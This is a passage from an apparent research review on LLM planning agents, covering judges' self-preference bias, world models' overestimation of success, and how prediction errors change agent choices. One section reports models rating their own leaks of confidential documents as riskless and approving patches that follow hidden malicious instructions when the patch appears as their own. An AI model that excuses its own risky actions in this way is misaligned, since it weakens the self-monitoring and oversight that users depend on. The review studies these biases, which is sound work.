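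The prompt also affected GPT-4's errors. In ordinary Blocksworld, asking it to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced wrong acceptances from 64 to 26 but raised wrong rejections from 24 to 37. Whether GPT-4 leaned towards accepting or rejecting plans evidently depended far more on the task and the prompt than on whether the plans were its own or supplied to it.

### Newer models as judges of plans

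In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to judge plans from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. About 58% of the plans were valid. GPT-4o judged 80.4% of the plans correctly, and GPT-5 judged 99.6% correctly even at low reasoning effort.

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 was biased towards predicting success on this test. Based on each model's reported precision and recall, GPT-4o accepted about 3% of the invalid plans and rejected 32% of the valid ones, so it underestimated success by 17 percentage points. GPT-5 accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans and rejected about 0.4% of the valid ones.

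Ramani and colleagues supplied all of these plans and did not ask either model to judge plans it had written. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a second call to the same model review only that model's own proposals. It approved every inapplicable action that ended an attempt, but the study did not test whether it would have been stricter with proposals from another source.

### Three possible causes

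The gap between the two sources is a difference between two conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{invalid, own}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{invalid, supplied})$$

For GPT-4 in Blocksworld, the gap was 0.38 − 0.11 = 0.27. A positive gap can have at least three causes, which need different remedies.

One is self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own model's output above what its quality warrants. For the same plan $x$,

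$$P(\text{accept} \mid x,\ \text{judge treats } x \text{ as its own}) > P(\text{accept} \mid x,\ \text{judge treats } x \text{ as another's})$$

Another is shared errors, in which the model makes the same mistake in both roles. In one Game of 24 problem, where the task is to reach 24 by combining four numbers, GPT-4 offered (6 − 1) × (4 − 1), which equals 15. If it makes the same slip when it checks the answer, it will accept it, whoever it takes the author to be. For an error $e$,

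$$P(\text{miss } e \mid \text{same model made } e) > P(\text{miss } e \mid \text{another model made } e)$$

The last cause is that the plan's flaws are hard for any judge to see. A capable model avoids obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes tend to be subtle, while a researcher who breaks a valid plan on purpose may leave an obvious fault. An unrelated judge $J'$ would then show a similar gap:

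$$P(J' \text{ accepts} \mid \text{invalid, own}) > P(J' \text{ accepts} \mid \text{invalid, supplied})$$

where "own" still refers to the first model's plans.

Shared errors alone can produce a very large gap. Suppose that in 20% of household tasks, a model overlooks the rule that an agent can hold only one object, both when it proposes actions and when it judges them. In those tasks, it proposes an impossible pickup 80% of the time and approves 90% of the impossible pickups it is asked about. In all other tasks, it proposes an impossible pickup 5% of the time and approves 10% of those it is asked about.

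The model proposes an impossible pickup in $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 20\%$ of tasks. In 80% of those cases it has overlooked the rule, so as judge it approves

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

of its own impossible pickups. If another model's mistakes are unrelated to the tasks in which this one overlooks the rule, it approves only

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 26\%$$

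of that model's. The gap is 48 points, although the judge has no information about who proposed what and no preference for itself.

Two tests that keep the plan the same can separate the causes. An author swap changes only who the judge is led to think wrote the plan, while a judge swap uses a different model to judge it.

| Cause of the gap | Effect of presenting the plan as another model's | Effect of using an unrelated judge |
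|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks |
| Shared errors | No change | The gap shrinks |
| Flaws hard for any judge | No change | No change |

Researchers who swap judges also have to account for differences in strictness. If model A accepts 50% of its own invalid plans and model B accepts 30% of the same plans, B may just be a stricter judge. Researchers can check this by having both models judge a third model's invalid plans. If A's acceptance rate is also 20 percentage points higher than B's on those plans, strictness explains the whole gap, without self-preference or shared errors.

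### Author swaps on agents' actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and computer actions, such as forwarding an email, and varied the apparent author. They stated the author outright in some prompts, for example by telling the model that it or another model had written the patch, and implied the author in others through the layout of the conversation. In the neutral layout, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the others, it appeared in the model's own previous reply, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

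Naming the author in the prompt made little difference. A model's average risk ratings for insecure code patches typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whichever author was named. The layout had a much larger effect.

The clearest results come from patches for real software problems, because running the tests shows which patches work. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in new conversations, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous reply, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose most for failing patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the corresponding layouts, the AUROC stayed at 0.99,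 so the layout does not make every judge lenient.

Shared errors and hard-to-spot flaws can't explain this drop, because both would also have lowered GPT-5's score in the new conversation. Its AUROC there was 0.99, so they had very little effect, at least on these patches. The drop occurs only when the model wrote the patch and the patch appears in its own part of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment bias, people's tendency to defend a course of action they have started, but leave open what causes it in models. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the effect.

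Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the neutral layout and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code when the patch appeared as its own.

These results make prompt layout important for planning agents. WebDreamer's judge receives the predicted changes in a separate prompt, an arrangement close to the neutral layout. An agent that proposes an action, predicts its result and approves the action in one reply is much closer to the layout that did worst. However, Khullar and colleagues tested short interactions, and the models rated actions and patches rather than predicted results.

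A judge that continues the agent's own conversation may also see the reasoning behind the plan, which a separate judge usually does not see. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that visible reasoning misled judges in much the same way whether or not the judges had written the answer themselves. An experimenter who shows the reasoning to only one of the judges could therefore mistake its influence for self-preference. Visible reasoning does not explain all of Khullar and colleagues' results, because the bias persisted after they removed it.

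### Two results that seem to disagree

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that models do rate work differently depending on who they are told produced it. This is a different team from the Chae and colleagues who built the web agent. Because a model might recognise its own style in written answers, they had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and then rate the selections. The prompt called a selection either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and half the time this was false.

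On a seven-point scale, selections labelled "own" averaged 4.9 and those with the other label averaged 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "own", and the true author had almost no effect on the scores. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

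The two studies found shifts of similar size, although one team treats its shift as a finding and the other considers its own negligible next to the effect of layout. The shift of about 0.4 points covers 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and Khullar and colleagues' half a point covers 5% of theirs. The labels pushed scores in a consistent direction in the story task, which has no right answer. Judges probably have less freedom to follow a label when a patch either works or fails.

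*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models defend their own flawed work, even in the conversation where they wrote it. Four mid-range models wrote short texts that broke a simple instruction, such as a ban on commas. A program confirmed the fault and found an edit that fixed it. The model that wrote the text then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation.

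Over 85 texts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so authors were if anything slightly more willing to accept a correction. However, this comparison has the strictness problem. Authors rejected about 15% of edits in all four families, while the rate for the models they were compared with ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on which model was the judge. That variation could hide a moderate self-preference. A planning agent's judge also has to find faults without help, which is harder than accepting a specific edit.

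### Models that prefer other models' answers

When a model is biased in judging its own answers, the bias does not always favour them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer, then paired answers whose average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each model chose between its own answer and a similarly scored one twice, with the order reversed the second time. They calculated how often the model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it picked a designated answer both times when neither was its own.

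Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Many of the models between these two had much smaller biases.

The baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They intend it to cancel out general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. But either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the rate at which the judge sticks to a choice. A model that prefers long answers and also writes them would still score as favouring itself, and a negative score could mean that a model prefers a style it seldom uses. The results are good evidence that some judges favour their own answers while others favour other models'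 answers, but weaker evidence that judges respond to authorship. Only three of the 100 requests involved code, and none was a planning problem with a checkable answer.

### The same judge on other models' mistakes

The remaining two studies compare how a model treats its own wrong answers with how it treats other models' wrong answers. The Blocksworld results lacked this like-for-like comparison.

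Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from questions that a model has answered wrongly. The model then has to choose between its wrong answer and a better one, and earlier studies counted every vote for the wrong answer as self-preference. But a model that cannot answer a question is also likely to be a poor judge of the answers. So the researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the better answer, and asked the judge again. Their measure for each question $x$ is

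$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but this was only 0.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Larger models kept more of the effect. Qwen2.5-72B's figure on a set of mathematics problems fell from 54% to 20 points. (All of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.)

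This control fully removes the effect of hard questions but only partly removes the effect of shared errors. If the judge and the other model gave the same wrong answer because of the same misconception, the judge would favour both and the difference would cancel, but if their wrong answers differed, the judge would favour only its own. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so shared errors about the final answer are unlikely to explain most of what remained.

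The judge still voted for a wrong answer in each of the cases that make up the 89.6%, so these cases matter for a planning agent. If the judge approves an impossible pickup, the agent wastes the action whether or not the judge would have approved the same pickup from another model. The corrected explanation does change the likely remedy, because hiding the author from the judge would not prevent these errors.

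Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closest to measuring false success rates by source. In the most relevant part of their study, 12 models wrote programs for 177 coding problems. Each model then judged whether each program passed particular tests, 5,685 in all. Deciding whether a program will pass a test is similar to a world model's task of predicting whether an action will work. The researchers ran the tests to obtain the true results, and then calculated a ratio for each judge:

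$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{judge predicts a pass} \mid \text{test fails, own program})}{P(\text{judge predicts a pass} \mid \text{test fails, unrelated model's program})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient towards its own plans and plans from other sources. Most of the 12 judges scored between 0.8 and 2.2, but GPT-oss-120B scored 6.0 and GPT-5 scored 20.2. On simple instructions like those Guey and Bougault used, every judge scored between 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.

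GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on the coding tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its false success rate on other models' programs must have been very low, and a ratio with a tiny denominator can easily become large. The mistakes a strong coding model still makes may also be unusually hard to detect. To check for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by the 12 judges' average accuracy on them and recalculated the ratio within each group.

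| Judge | All programs | Hardest to judge (50–60% correct) | 60–70% | 70–80% | Easiest to judge (80–90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

If hard flaws fully explained the leniency, every ratio would be close to 1 within each group. GPT-5's ratio falls, so hard flaws explain some of its leniency, but the ratio is still about 14 in the two hardest groups. The zero in the last group may only mean that there were no cases to count. GPT-oss-120B's ratio nearly disappears among the hardest programs, and its high values among the easier ones are very uncertain.

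Pombal and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to self-preference. They may be right, but they did not vary the stated author, so shared errors would explain the difference equally well. A model that misunderstands a line of code when writing it may misunderstand it again when judging the program. GPT-5 rated its own patches almost perfectly in Khullar and colleagues' neutral layout, which is evidence against large shared errors, although rating a whole patch is a different task from predicting the result of one test.

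Anyone who saw only GPT-5's high accuracy on other models' programs would have had almost no warning of how it judged its own. Its 99.6% accuracy on supplied plans could be just as poor a guide to how it judges plans it wrote.

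## Explanations for the lean towards success

A judge that shares the policy's mistakes may approve a bad plan, but this does not explain why a world model predicts that the plan will succeed. In a few recorded cases, the model seems to have copied a misleading memory of an earlier success. Four broader explanations could apply to any world model. Its training data may contain too few failures, it may lean towards good outcomes in general, its input may leave out the fact that decides the outcome, or its prompt may reveal the goal. These explanations also have to account for exceptions, since the world models that Li and colleagues trained for ALFWorld hardly overestimated success at all, while most of those given only the agent's orders in Diplomacy did so by more than 40 points.

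### Too few failures in the training data

Suppose 100 recorded clicks on "Add to Cart" include 80 that worked and 20 that failed. An unset size menu is ten times as likely before a failed click as before one that worked. For a page $x$ with an unset menu, the odds of failure are

$$\frac{P(\text{fails}\mid x)}{P(\text{works}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{fails})}{P(x\mid \text{works})}\times\frac{P(\text{fails})}{P(\text{works})}=10\times\frac{20}{80}=2.5$$

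A model trained on all 100 clicks should therefore predict failure. If developers first remove 18 of the 20 failures, the odds of failure drop to $10 \times 2/80 = 0.25$, and a well-trained model should predict success on the same page. It still learns how informative the menu is, but failure is now too rare in its data for that clue to change the prediction. Such filters are common. Dreamer-7B, DynaWeb and Qwen-AgentWorld all removed steps from their web data that had failed, were invalid or changed nothing.

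Most experiments on this cause use robots. In *MIRABENCH*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that take a first image and an action and generate a video of what happens next. They suspected that models trained mostly on successful demonstrations learn which success usually follows a given scene and give little weight to the action.

To test this, they altered successful action sequences in ways that should cause failure, such as halving the robot's grip or opening its hand while it carried an object. Their optimism measure is in effect a false success rate for video:

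$$\text{optimism bias}=P(\text{video shows success}\mid\text{altered action should fail})$$

It ranged from 13% to 87% across the 12 models. The researchers also compared the DreamDojo models before and after further training on successful demonstrations.

| Video model | Normal tasks completed | False success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 51% |
| The same after training on successes | 92% | 77% |
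| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 87% |
| The same after training on successes | 92% | 87% |

The smaller model's results fit the explanation and the larger model's don't, although the larger model's false-success rate had little room to rise. The percentages are consistent with 39 test cases per model, which would mean the smaller model's false successes rose from 20 to 30. That increase is also hard to interpret because of how false successes were counted. A language model that can read images compared late frames of the videos for the normal and altered actions, and counted a false success if the object ended up in much the same place in both. Before the extra training, the smaller model seldom completed a task even with normal actions, so some of its "false successes" may have been cases where the task failed in both videos.

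Yang and colleagues also assumed, without executing them, that all altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues executed actions altered in the same ways, at various strengths and on a different set of simulated tasks, and 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Some of the predicted successes that were counted as false in the video test may therefore have been correct.

Xu and colleagues' own experiment is stronger because it changed the training data and then tested the model on confirmed failures. Further training on the official data left their robot model's value optimism at 80%. Adding altered demonstrations, some that failed and some that still succeeded, reduced it to between 30% and 43% in four separate training runs. In the run reported in most detail, the model's AUROC for separating successes from failures also rose from 0.50 to 0.74, but the share of successes it wrongly predicted as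 failures rose from 31% to 38%.

The kind of failure mattered more than the number. Xu and colleagues compared two equal-sized sets of failures, one made by altering demonstrations and the other taken from the robot's own attempts. The altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the scores for successful and failing actions, while the robot's own attempts produced a gap of only 0.014. One likely reason is that a model trained on only one action from each starting point can predict the outcome from the scene without using the action. An altered demonstration adds a second action from the same starting point, with a different result.

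Other work on visual world models gives weaker support for the same explanation. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) reports that a model generated false successes when actions were noisy, and fewer of them after training on noisy data. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses failures from half-trained policies to teach its model the fine differences between success and failure. These failures resemble the kind that helped least in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so it is unclear which kinds are most useful.

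### Evidence from text

The search found no study that trains text world models on different shares of failed actions and compares their false success rates. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, because their training data kept both the games that GPT-4o won and those it lost. In their evaluation, GPT-4o won 99% of TextWorld games and 29% to 58% of games in the other three environments. If its win rates were similar in the training games, TextWorld's training data had by far the fewest failures. TextWorld also had the largest success inflation, at 8 to 9 points. But the other three environments don't follow this pattern, and TextWorld differs in other ways, such as giving the world model less information about the starting state.

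Their ScienceWorld comparison between GPT-4o's games and a mixed set from four agents is more informative. In the evaluation, GPT-4o won 35% of its games and the four agents won 48% on average. The mixed set turned an underestimate of success into an overestimate for new agents, and also for the four agents themselves, from 2 points too low to 6 points too high. The explanation predicts this change, but the mixed set also contained more varied play, which could have had its own effect.

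Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a text model can learn to predict failures when its data include them. They kept training a world model on everything their agent did in ScienceWorld, including commands that the game rejected. The model predicted 99% of the rejections, so its false success rate on those commands was about 1%. The rejected commands were only those that the game could not match to any action, so the result does not show how often the model would miss other failures.

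They also tested a world model that they stopped updating. As the agent's behaviour changed, the share of rejections the model predicted fell from 97% to 92%, and the share of its predicted rejections that were real fell from 98% to 89%. By the end it was predicting slightly more rejections than occurred. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) attributes invented content mainly to situations that the training data barely cover. Poor coverage probably makes predictions less accurate, but in this case it did not make them lean towards success.

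*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a text model on both failed and successful runs, but had no comparison model trained only on successes. A direct test of whether scarce failures cause the lean towards success would train several models on the same number of transitions, with perhaps 2%, 10% and 40% failures. If the false success rate on new failures barely changed between models, scarce failures could not be an important cause.

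### A general lean towards good outcomes

Language models might overestimate the chance of good outcomes on any subject, in which case their predictions about actions would be just one example. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 short scenarios, such as whether someone will pass an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success, $s^+$, and separately the chance of failure, $s^-$, both from 0 to 100. The bias score is

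$$\text{Skew}=s^+-(100-s^-)$$

Consistent estimates add up to 100 and give a score of zero. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models were optimistic by this measure, with scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

This interpretation has a serious problem because the formula is equivalent to $s^+ + s^- - 100$, so exchanging success and failure leaves the score unchanged. A model that favors failure, giving it 70% and success 50%, scores +20, while one that gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero. A positive score therefore shows that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome it is asked about. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored +13.1, gave successes an average of 57% and failures 56%. Cho and Koshiyama themselves describe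 this as joint inflation rather than directional optimism.

The result could still matter for planning, because agent designers usually ask about progress or success. A model with a positive score would probably overestimate success if asked whether an action will work, and overestimate failure if asked whether it will fail. But the tendency disappeared when the scenario stated the true rate. It also depended on the training that turns a base model into a chat model, which lowered the score by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models tested and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models.

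In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents about their own unfinished tasks, which is closer to planning. Five models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run, then replayed it up to successive points and asked the model how much more of a resource, such as tokens or money, it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

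In all 20 pairs of model and environment, ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still labelled the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In about half of the 1,094 failed runs, the model never labelled the task impossible. On successful runs, it wrongly labelled the task impossible at only 2% to 7% of the sampled points.

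Lin and colleagues take this as support for their "optimistic prior" hypothesis, but they define that prior as a general tendency to underestimate the remaining budget, which only restates the finding. A model could also underestimate the budget because it estimates what a run would use if nothing went wrong. Setbacks can increase the budget a task uses much more than good luck can reduce it, so such estimates would usually be too low even if the model had no preference for good outcomes.

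A general lean should also persist when the world model has all the information it needs. In Diplomacy, the lean mostly disappeared once the models received every player's orders. Saban and colleagues' models, which predicted the responses of software and games, slightly underestimated success overall. These results rule out a strong lean that affects every prediction, though a weaker one could still matter when the evidence is unclear. Researchers could check for a weaker lean by testing the same models on everyday scenarios and on actions that fail. If the models with the most optimistic predictions for the scenarios did not also have the highest false success rates, a general lean would be an unlikely cause.

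### A deciding fact missing from the input

When the input does not show whether an action will work, a model may predict the usual outcome. If 5% of clicks on "Add to Cart" fail because of stock levels that the page does not show, a world model that always predicts the most likely result has a success inflation of 5 points and a false success rate of 100%, even if it has learned the 5% failure rate exactly.

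If the model instead sampled its predictions in proportion to their probability, it would predict success 95% of the time. The inflation would disappear, but the false success rate would still be 95%, because the model cannot distinguish the clicks that will fail from those that will succeed. Sampling therefore offers a way to separate two of the explanations. It should remove inflation caused only by missing facts, but not inflation caused by training data with too few failures, because a model trained on such data has learned the wrong success rate.

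The best evidence for this explanation is Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, in which adding the other players' orders removed most of the inflation.

The ordinary case is sometimes failure. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate software tools, includes a call that submitted three observations with map coordinates. The real tool accepted all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that it would reject them as duplicates made within one minute, and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that it would reject valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. The tool's code contained no rule that would reject the call, but the models assumed checks that such software often has.

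Missing facts should therefore push predictions towards whatever usually happens. If a world model still predicted success where most attempts fail for hidden reasons, there would have to be another cause. Missing facts also can't explain errors that a model makes despite having the relevant information. Most of the violated preconditions in GPT-5.4's kitchen plans were errors of this kind, and they disappeared when the prompt made the model keep track of the state.

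### The goal in the prompt

A world model that is told the agent's goal, as Chae and colleagues' web model was, could fill gaps in its predictions with what the agent wants, such as a blue jacket in the search results. If $s_t$ were the complete state, the goal $g$ would make no difference to the real result:

$$P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,g)=P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Because an agent sees only part of the state, its goal can be useful evidence about the rest. Benchmark designers usually set tasks that can be completed, so a request to buy a blue jacket suggests that the shop sells one. Removing the goal could therefore make some predictions less accurate, which complicates any test of whether the goal biases predictions towards success.

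A search found no study that compares the same world model with and without the goal. Indirect evidence suggests that giving the model the goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for false predictions of success. Gao and colleagues' world model received the task description and still identified 99% of rejected commands. In Yang and colleagues' video test, the models controlled by motor commands received no written goal, but their false success rates ranged from 51% to 87%. Neither result rules out an effect in prompted language models, which have had no training on the environment that would teach them that its responses do not depend on the goal.

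Giving the world model a false goal would be more informative than removing the true one. In the search for a blue jacket, a researcher could tell the model that the agent wants a red umbrella and leave the page and the action unchanged. If umbrellas then appeared in the predicted results, the goal would be shaping the prediction. This explanation would be wrong if the predictions stayed the same across many such swaps.

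### Which explanations have experimental support

The explanation that models lack relevant information has the strongest support in language models, because Ni and colleagues tested it directly. However, they used only one game, where the hidden facts were opponents' choices. The explanation that training data contains too few failures has experimental support in robot models, where the kind of failure mattered more than the number. For text models, the evidence is a comparison between two training sets that also differed in other ways.

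It is still a conjecture that a general lean towards good outcomes explains world models' errors. Agents underestimate what their tasks will cost, but no experiment connects this to their predictions about individual actions. The effect of revealing the goal is also a conjecture, but it would be the easiest of the four explanations to test, since the test only requires changing the prompt.

Scarce failures in the training data and missing facts in the prompt probably worsen each other's effects. If the page contains no clue about whether a click will fail, the first factor in the odds formula is 1, and the prediction depends entirely on how common failures were in training. Filtering out failed clicks would then distort predictions most where the model has the least information. An experiment that varied both the share of failures in training and the facts in the prompt could measure how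 much each contributes.

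## Effects on the agent's actions and on training

A false prediction changes what an agent does only if it changes which candidate action scores highest. If the world model overrates every candidate by the same amount, the agent chooses the same action it would with perfect predictions. Overestimation does harm when the model overrates actions that would fail more than actions that would succeed.

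### When a false prediction changes the choice

Suppose an agent has to buy a rain jacket and has not yet chosen a size. The policy proposes three actions, and the judge scores each by the chance that the agent will complete the purchase after taking it. Clicking "Add to Cart" without a size will fail, but the true chance of completing the purchase is still above zero because the agent can read the error and recover.

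| Action | True chance | All overrated by 0.20 | Only the failing click overrated, by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose size M | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Click "Add to Cart" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Scroll to the reviews | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the world model overrates every action equally, the agent still chooses the size. If it overrates only the failing click, the agent makes that click, and its chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The average overestimate is 0.20 in the first case and only 0.10 in the second, so it is a poor guide to how much damage a world model does.

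Let $\mu_i$ be the true chance for action $i$ and $b_i$ the amount by which its score is too high. The agent prefers a worse action $j$ to a better action $i$ only if

$$b_j - b_i > \mu_i - \mu_j$$

Here the difference in overrating is 0.30 and the true gap is 0.20. If the failing click were overrated by only 0.15, the overrating would not change the agent's choice.

Missed failures are a harmful kind of error because they raise the scores of failing actions and leave those of working actions alone. If a world model predicted success for everything, the judge would pick whichever action would be most useful if it worked. Putting the jacket in the cart is a bigger step than choosing a size, so the click would probably win. (An agent with no world model might make the same mistake, so the prediction doesn't necessarily make things worse.)

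Overrating all actions equally can still do harm when an agent compares a score with a fixed threshold. For example, an agent that buys a non-refundable ticket only if its plan's predicted chance of working is at least 80% would buy it when the prediction is 90%, even if the true chance is 70%. The same applies to decisions about when to stop or ask a person for help.

### Desktop agents with real screenshots as predictions

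One way to measure how much prediction errors affect an agent is to replace the predictions with real outcomes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues did this for 360 desktop tasks in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. At each step, the policy proposed three actions and a judge running on the same model as the policy picked one. Depending on the condition, the judge saw no prediction, a text prediction made with Mei and colleagues' R-WoM method, or real screenshots of the actions' results. To get the screenshots, the researchers saved the virtual machine's state, executed a proposed action, recorded the screen and restored the saved state.

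They also gave the policy and the judge a tutorial for each task in some runs. These are the success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with a limit of 50 steps:

| What the judge saw | With tutorials | Without tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| Text prediction, one step ahead | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| Text prediction, two steps | 51.5% | 49.4% |
| Text prediction, three steps | 52.3% | – |
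| Real screenshots, one step | 57.5% | 46.8% |
| Real screenshots, two steps | 57.7% | 50.6% |
| Real screenshots, three steps | 58.0% | – |

With tutorials, even perfect predictions added at most 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs. Without tutorials, two steps of real screenshots added 3.2 points, or 4.2 points when the limit was 15 steps. The tutorials added 10 points. Mei and colleagues had compared their agent with one that had no tutorials, so much of the benefit they found probably came from the tutorials rather than the predictions.

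The gap between text predictions and real screenshots, 3.5 to 6.2 points with tutorials, is a rough estimate of how much prediction errors lower performance, because a screenshot also shows the judge much more than a short description does. Nguyen and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to invented content in the text predictions, but do not report how often a prediction made a failing action look successful.

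The effect of text predictions varied by model and task. With tutorials and one-step predictions, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 46.8% to 40.2%, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B's went from 71.0% to 71.7%. But on 169 tasks in specialised scientific programs, the newer model's score fell from 48.3% to 42.6%. Each model made its own predictions, so the newer model probably did worse on these tasks because it knew less about how the software behaves.

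To find out why real screenshots helped so little, the researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the causes of failure in 2,116 runs that used them. Most often, the policy and the judge wrongly concluded that the task was already complete, and the judge chose the action that ended the run. The next most common problem was that the judge could not tell from the future screenshots which action made progress, and it often chose one that had already failed. No one checked the full set of labels by hand, so the order of the categories is more reliable than their exact sizes.

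Both problems are errors by the judge, so a better world model would not fix them. An agent can overestimate its success even when every prediction it receives is correct.

In a sample of 40 tasks that the agent solved only with the screenshots, they helped when an action had an obvious visible effect, such as creating a file, or when the agent had too few steps to try the alternatives itself.

These results apply to judges from one model family, which Nguyen and colleagues prompted without further training. In ALFWorld, true results clearly helped Gao and colleagues' agent, which used a trained critic as its judge. Perfect predictions also helped in Zhang and colleagues' test of WorldEvolver. How much a correct prediction helps an agent evidently depends on the judge that scores it.

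### Agents that choose when to predict

The desktop agents received predictions at every step. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), agents instead decided when to consult a world model. The agents, nine models that can read images, played two puzzle games, navigated 3D scenes and controlled a robot arm. The world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct.

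Each model played under three conditions: without the world model, with the option of using it, and with instructions to simulate every action first.

| Model | Episodes in which it used the optional world model | Success without | Success with option | Success when told to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
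| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

Six of the nine agents did worse when they had the option of using a world model, and all nine did worse when told to simulate. On questions about still images, where a video generator supplied the predictions, the optional world model changed average accuracy by no more than one percentage point, and GPT-5 never used it.

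The last column exaggerates the harm, because simulated actions counted towards the limit of 15 turns. When told to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.4 turns per episode, of which 12.3 were simulations and only about two were real actions. Without a world model, it averaged 9.3 real actions. Lost turns may also explain part of Llama-4-Maverick's eight-point drop when simulation was optional, since it averaged nearly five simulations per episode.

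They explain GPT-5's results less well. With the robot arm, GPT-5 averaged only three simulations per episode when told to simulate, but its success rate still fell from 19% to 9%.

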